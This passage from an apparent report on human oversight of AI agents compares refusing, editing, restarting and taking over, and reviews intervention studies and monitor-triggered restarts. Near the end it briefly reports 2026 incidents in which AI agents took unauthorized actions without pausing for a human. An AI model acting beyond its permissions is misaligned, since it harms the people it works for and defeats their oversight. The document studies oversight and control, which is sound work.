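The alternatives to editing differ in how much work they take and in what they teach.

| Intervention | Main cost | Earlier work | What the overseer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | A decision | Left unused | That this action was wrong |
| Editing | Reading the record and finding everything the fault affected | Mostly kept | Whether a suspected cause was the real one |
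| Restarting with better instructions | Writing the instructions and repeating the work | Discarded | Which instruction prevents the fault |
| Taking over by hand | Doing the remaining steps | Kept | Whether and how the task can be done |

Editing takes the least effort when the fault is local and easy to check. Typing the correction is often the smallest part of the work. Some of the interviewed developers said they had to review an agent's code again each time it fixed something, because it might have made other changes as well.

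Restarting clears away old conclusions that can undermine an edit, but it also discards good work and doesn't undo anything the first attempt did outside the task. Its advantage over editing is that the overseer can reuse the instruction. Correcting 900 to 90 fixes one order, whereas telling the agent to compare each price with the last invoice could prevent the same mistake in later orders. One developer called an agent's file of standing instructions "the most important asset" to maintain and improve.

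A task that is going badly may not be worth restarting, because the new attempt may go badly too. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, showed that automatic restarts triggered by a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending entirely on how likely the new attempt was to succeed with the remaining budget.

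Suppose half of all attempts would fail if they continued, and the monitor is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It restarts half of them, 45% that would have failed and 5% that would have succeeded. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $R$, the change in the success rate is

$$0.5R - 0.05$$

This is a loss of 5 points if new attempts always fail ($R = 0$) and a gain of 35 if they succeed 80% of the time.

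Jain and Vedam also analyzed recorded runs on 19 programming issues. One model appeared to gain 2.29 points from restarting, but the difference came from a single failed attempt, and another model lost 42.29 points. Clearing the conversation but keeping the agent's changes to the files didn't help either. No human improved the instructions in these experiments, so they don't test that kind of restart. But they suggest that restarting has little value in itself and that any benefit would have to come from what the human adds.

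A user who takes over by hand doesn't have to rely on the agent to follow corrections. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users sometimes stop an agent early and take control to avoid mistakes, especially ones they can't undo. The agent may then resume without information about what they did. In Plover, for example, a user's manual actions don't yet update the plan.

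### What the intervention studies tested

Plover has the strongest repair results. Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 desktop and web tasks that an earlier evaluation had reported as failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran them in Plover with the same model and no human help. Twenty-six still failed or succeeded only partly. The first author then repeated those 26 tasks, intervening when something went wrong, and 17 succeeded fully, 6 succeeded partly and 3 failed. Twenty-three therefore improved, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task.

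Each intervention took less than 30 seconds, not counting the time spent watching and working out what was wrong. The first author also knew the system better than an ordinary user would. In the TaskVM paper, Yang and colleagues therefore present the result as an upper bound on what this kind of repair can achieve.

Another weakness of the comparison is that 12 of the 38 supposed failures succeeded in Plover without human help. Plover's planner may explain some of these successes, but others probably came from trying again. The 26 remaining tasks had no second run without help, so it's unclear how many would have succeeded anyway. About eight would have succeeded at the same rate, but the true number is probably lower because these were the harder tasks.

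Plover also doesn't test editing alone. The author could rewrite the plan, give instructions in words or draw on a screenshot, and the software proposed a recovery step when it detected that the agent was stuck. Direct plan edits were used in six of the 26 repairs. They were the only recovery method listed in two of those six, and both repairs succeeded fully. In three other repairs, the only method listed was the software's recovery step.

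Two of the three remaining failures combined a planning error with a long run of unproductive actions, so the mistake had spread through the plan, the history and the screen. Each intervention fixed only part of it. Stopping the task earlier might have helped more than improving the edit.

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested letting users take over from an agent. CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each action the agent proposes and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, click and type on the page, and hand control back. CowPilot adds the user's actions to the agent's history, which avoids the gap in Plover's plan.

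Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 web tasks. Working with a GPT-4o agent, they succeeded on 95% of the tasks, compared with 48% for the agent alone and 89% for the humans alone. The humans took 15.2% of the steps, an average of 1.14 per task, compared with 9.93 when they worked alone. This is good evidence that a few human actions can make an agent succeed much more often, at least when the humans are experts. The 6-point gain over humans working alone is less than two tasks, which is too small to show that working with the agent is more accurate.

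The share of steps that users take also understates their effort, because it leaves out the time they spend watching. A user who wants to catch a bad action within five seconds has to watch nearly all the time. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell to 81%, below that of humans working alone, and users had to take 47% of the steps.

Magentic-UI's main test of human help used another language model as the user, on 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark. Agents using GPT-4o answered 30.3% correctly on their own. They answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6% with one that had no plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

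The agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks in the first case and 4.3% in the second, which suggests that occasional help can make a large difference. But help during the run can't account for the whole gain, because even if every request in the first case had turned a failure into a success, that would explain only 10 of the 21.6 points. The simulated user also gave feedback on the plan before work began, and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The researchers call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in without being asked. But the results could also overstate the benefit, because a real person may not have a solution plan to hand.

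| Setup | Who helped | Success alone | Success with help | Measured human effort | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plover | First author | 0 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 2.04 interventions per task | Instructions, marks on screenshots, plan edits and automatic recovery |
| CowPilot, GPT-4o | Three researchers | 48% | 95% | 15.2% of steps | Taking over |
| CowPilot, Llama 3.1 8B | Three researchers | 4% | 81% | 47% of steps | Taking over |
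| Magentic-UI, solution plan | Language model | 30.3% | 51.9% | None | Planning, answering requests and giving final answers |
| Magentic-UI, stronger model | Language model | 30.3% | 42.6% | None | Planning, answering requests and giving final answers |

In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI. Ten of them changed the plan while the agent was running, with mixed success. One complained that the agent seemed to have a fixed idea of what it wanted to do. Four asked for a third option besides approving or refusing an action. The study shows that most of these participants wanted to edit the plan, but not how much editing helps. Its pizza and aquarium tasks match those in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, so the participants may well be the same 12 people. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

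*When to Forget* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study edits made by software. It takes a checkpoint whose history includes a block of failed actions or rejected ideas, and continues from it with the block either unchanged or edited. The agent and starting environment stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the edit. The same text can need different treatment at different checkpoints, depending on which problems are still unresolved. Using this design with human edits, and adding groups that could only refuse or restart, would show directly what editing adds. None of the interviews or the Plover, CowPilot and Magentic-UI studies did this.

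### Too many tasks, and tasks that never stop

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and 5% of them stop for a human. If editing takes ten minutes per stop, the 500 stops take 83 hours, more than ten people can handle in a working day. Refusing all 500 at one minute each would take about eight hours. These numbers are invented, but the time humans need for editing grows with the number of tasks.

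The company can reduce the load by editing only tasks that would lose a lot of work if restarted. The interviewed developers gave agents small tasks, so they could restart one without losing much. A task that has run for two days is more worth saving, but its record is longer and harder to check. This limits how far editing can scale, even if the company uses it selectively.

Many stops may also have the same cause. If 200 orders stop because a supplier has changed how it writes prices, an engineer can fix the program that reads the prices and rerun that step in all 200. This is far more efficient than editing each order, but a wrong fix would affect all 200 orders, so the engineer should try the fix on a few first.

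People can also leave most of the changes to the agents. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a model's developers analyzed their own project using 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed methods and made the revisions, while humans gave feedback and made most of the final decisions. People who work this way don't have to make every edit by hand, but they still have to judge whether the revisions are right.

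None of this helps with a task that never stops. In the invented example, 400 of the 1,000 faulty tasks never do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents often carried on long after they had enough evidence that they were stuck. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions without first stopping for a human, so nobody had a paused task to edit.

A monitor that pauses running tasks can turn some of these cases into blocked tasks. The overseer can then inspect the data context to see what happened and plan any compensating actions, but the first harmful action may already be complete. For faults that no monitor catches in time, protection must come from limits outside the task. If the company's payment card had a 5,000 limit, the card issuer would decline a 10,800 payment even if the agent never paused.
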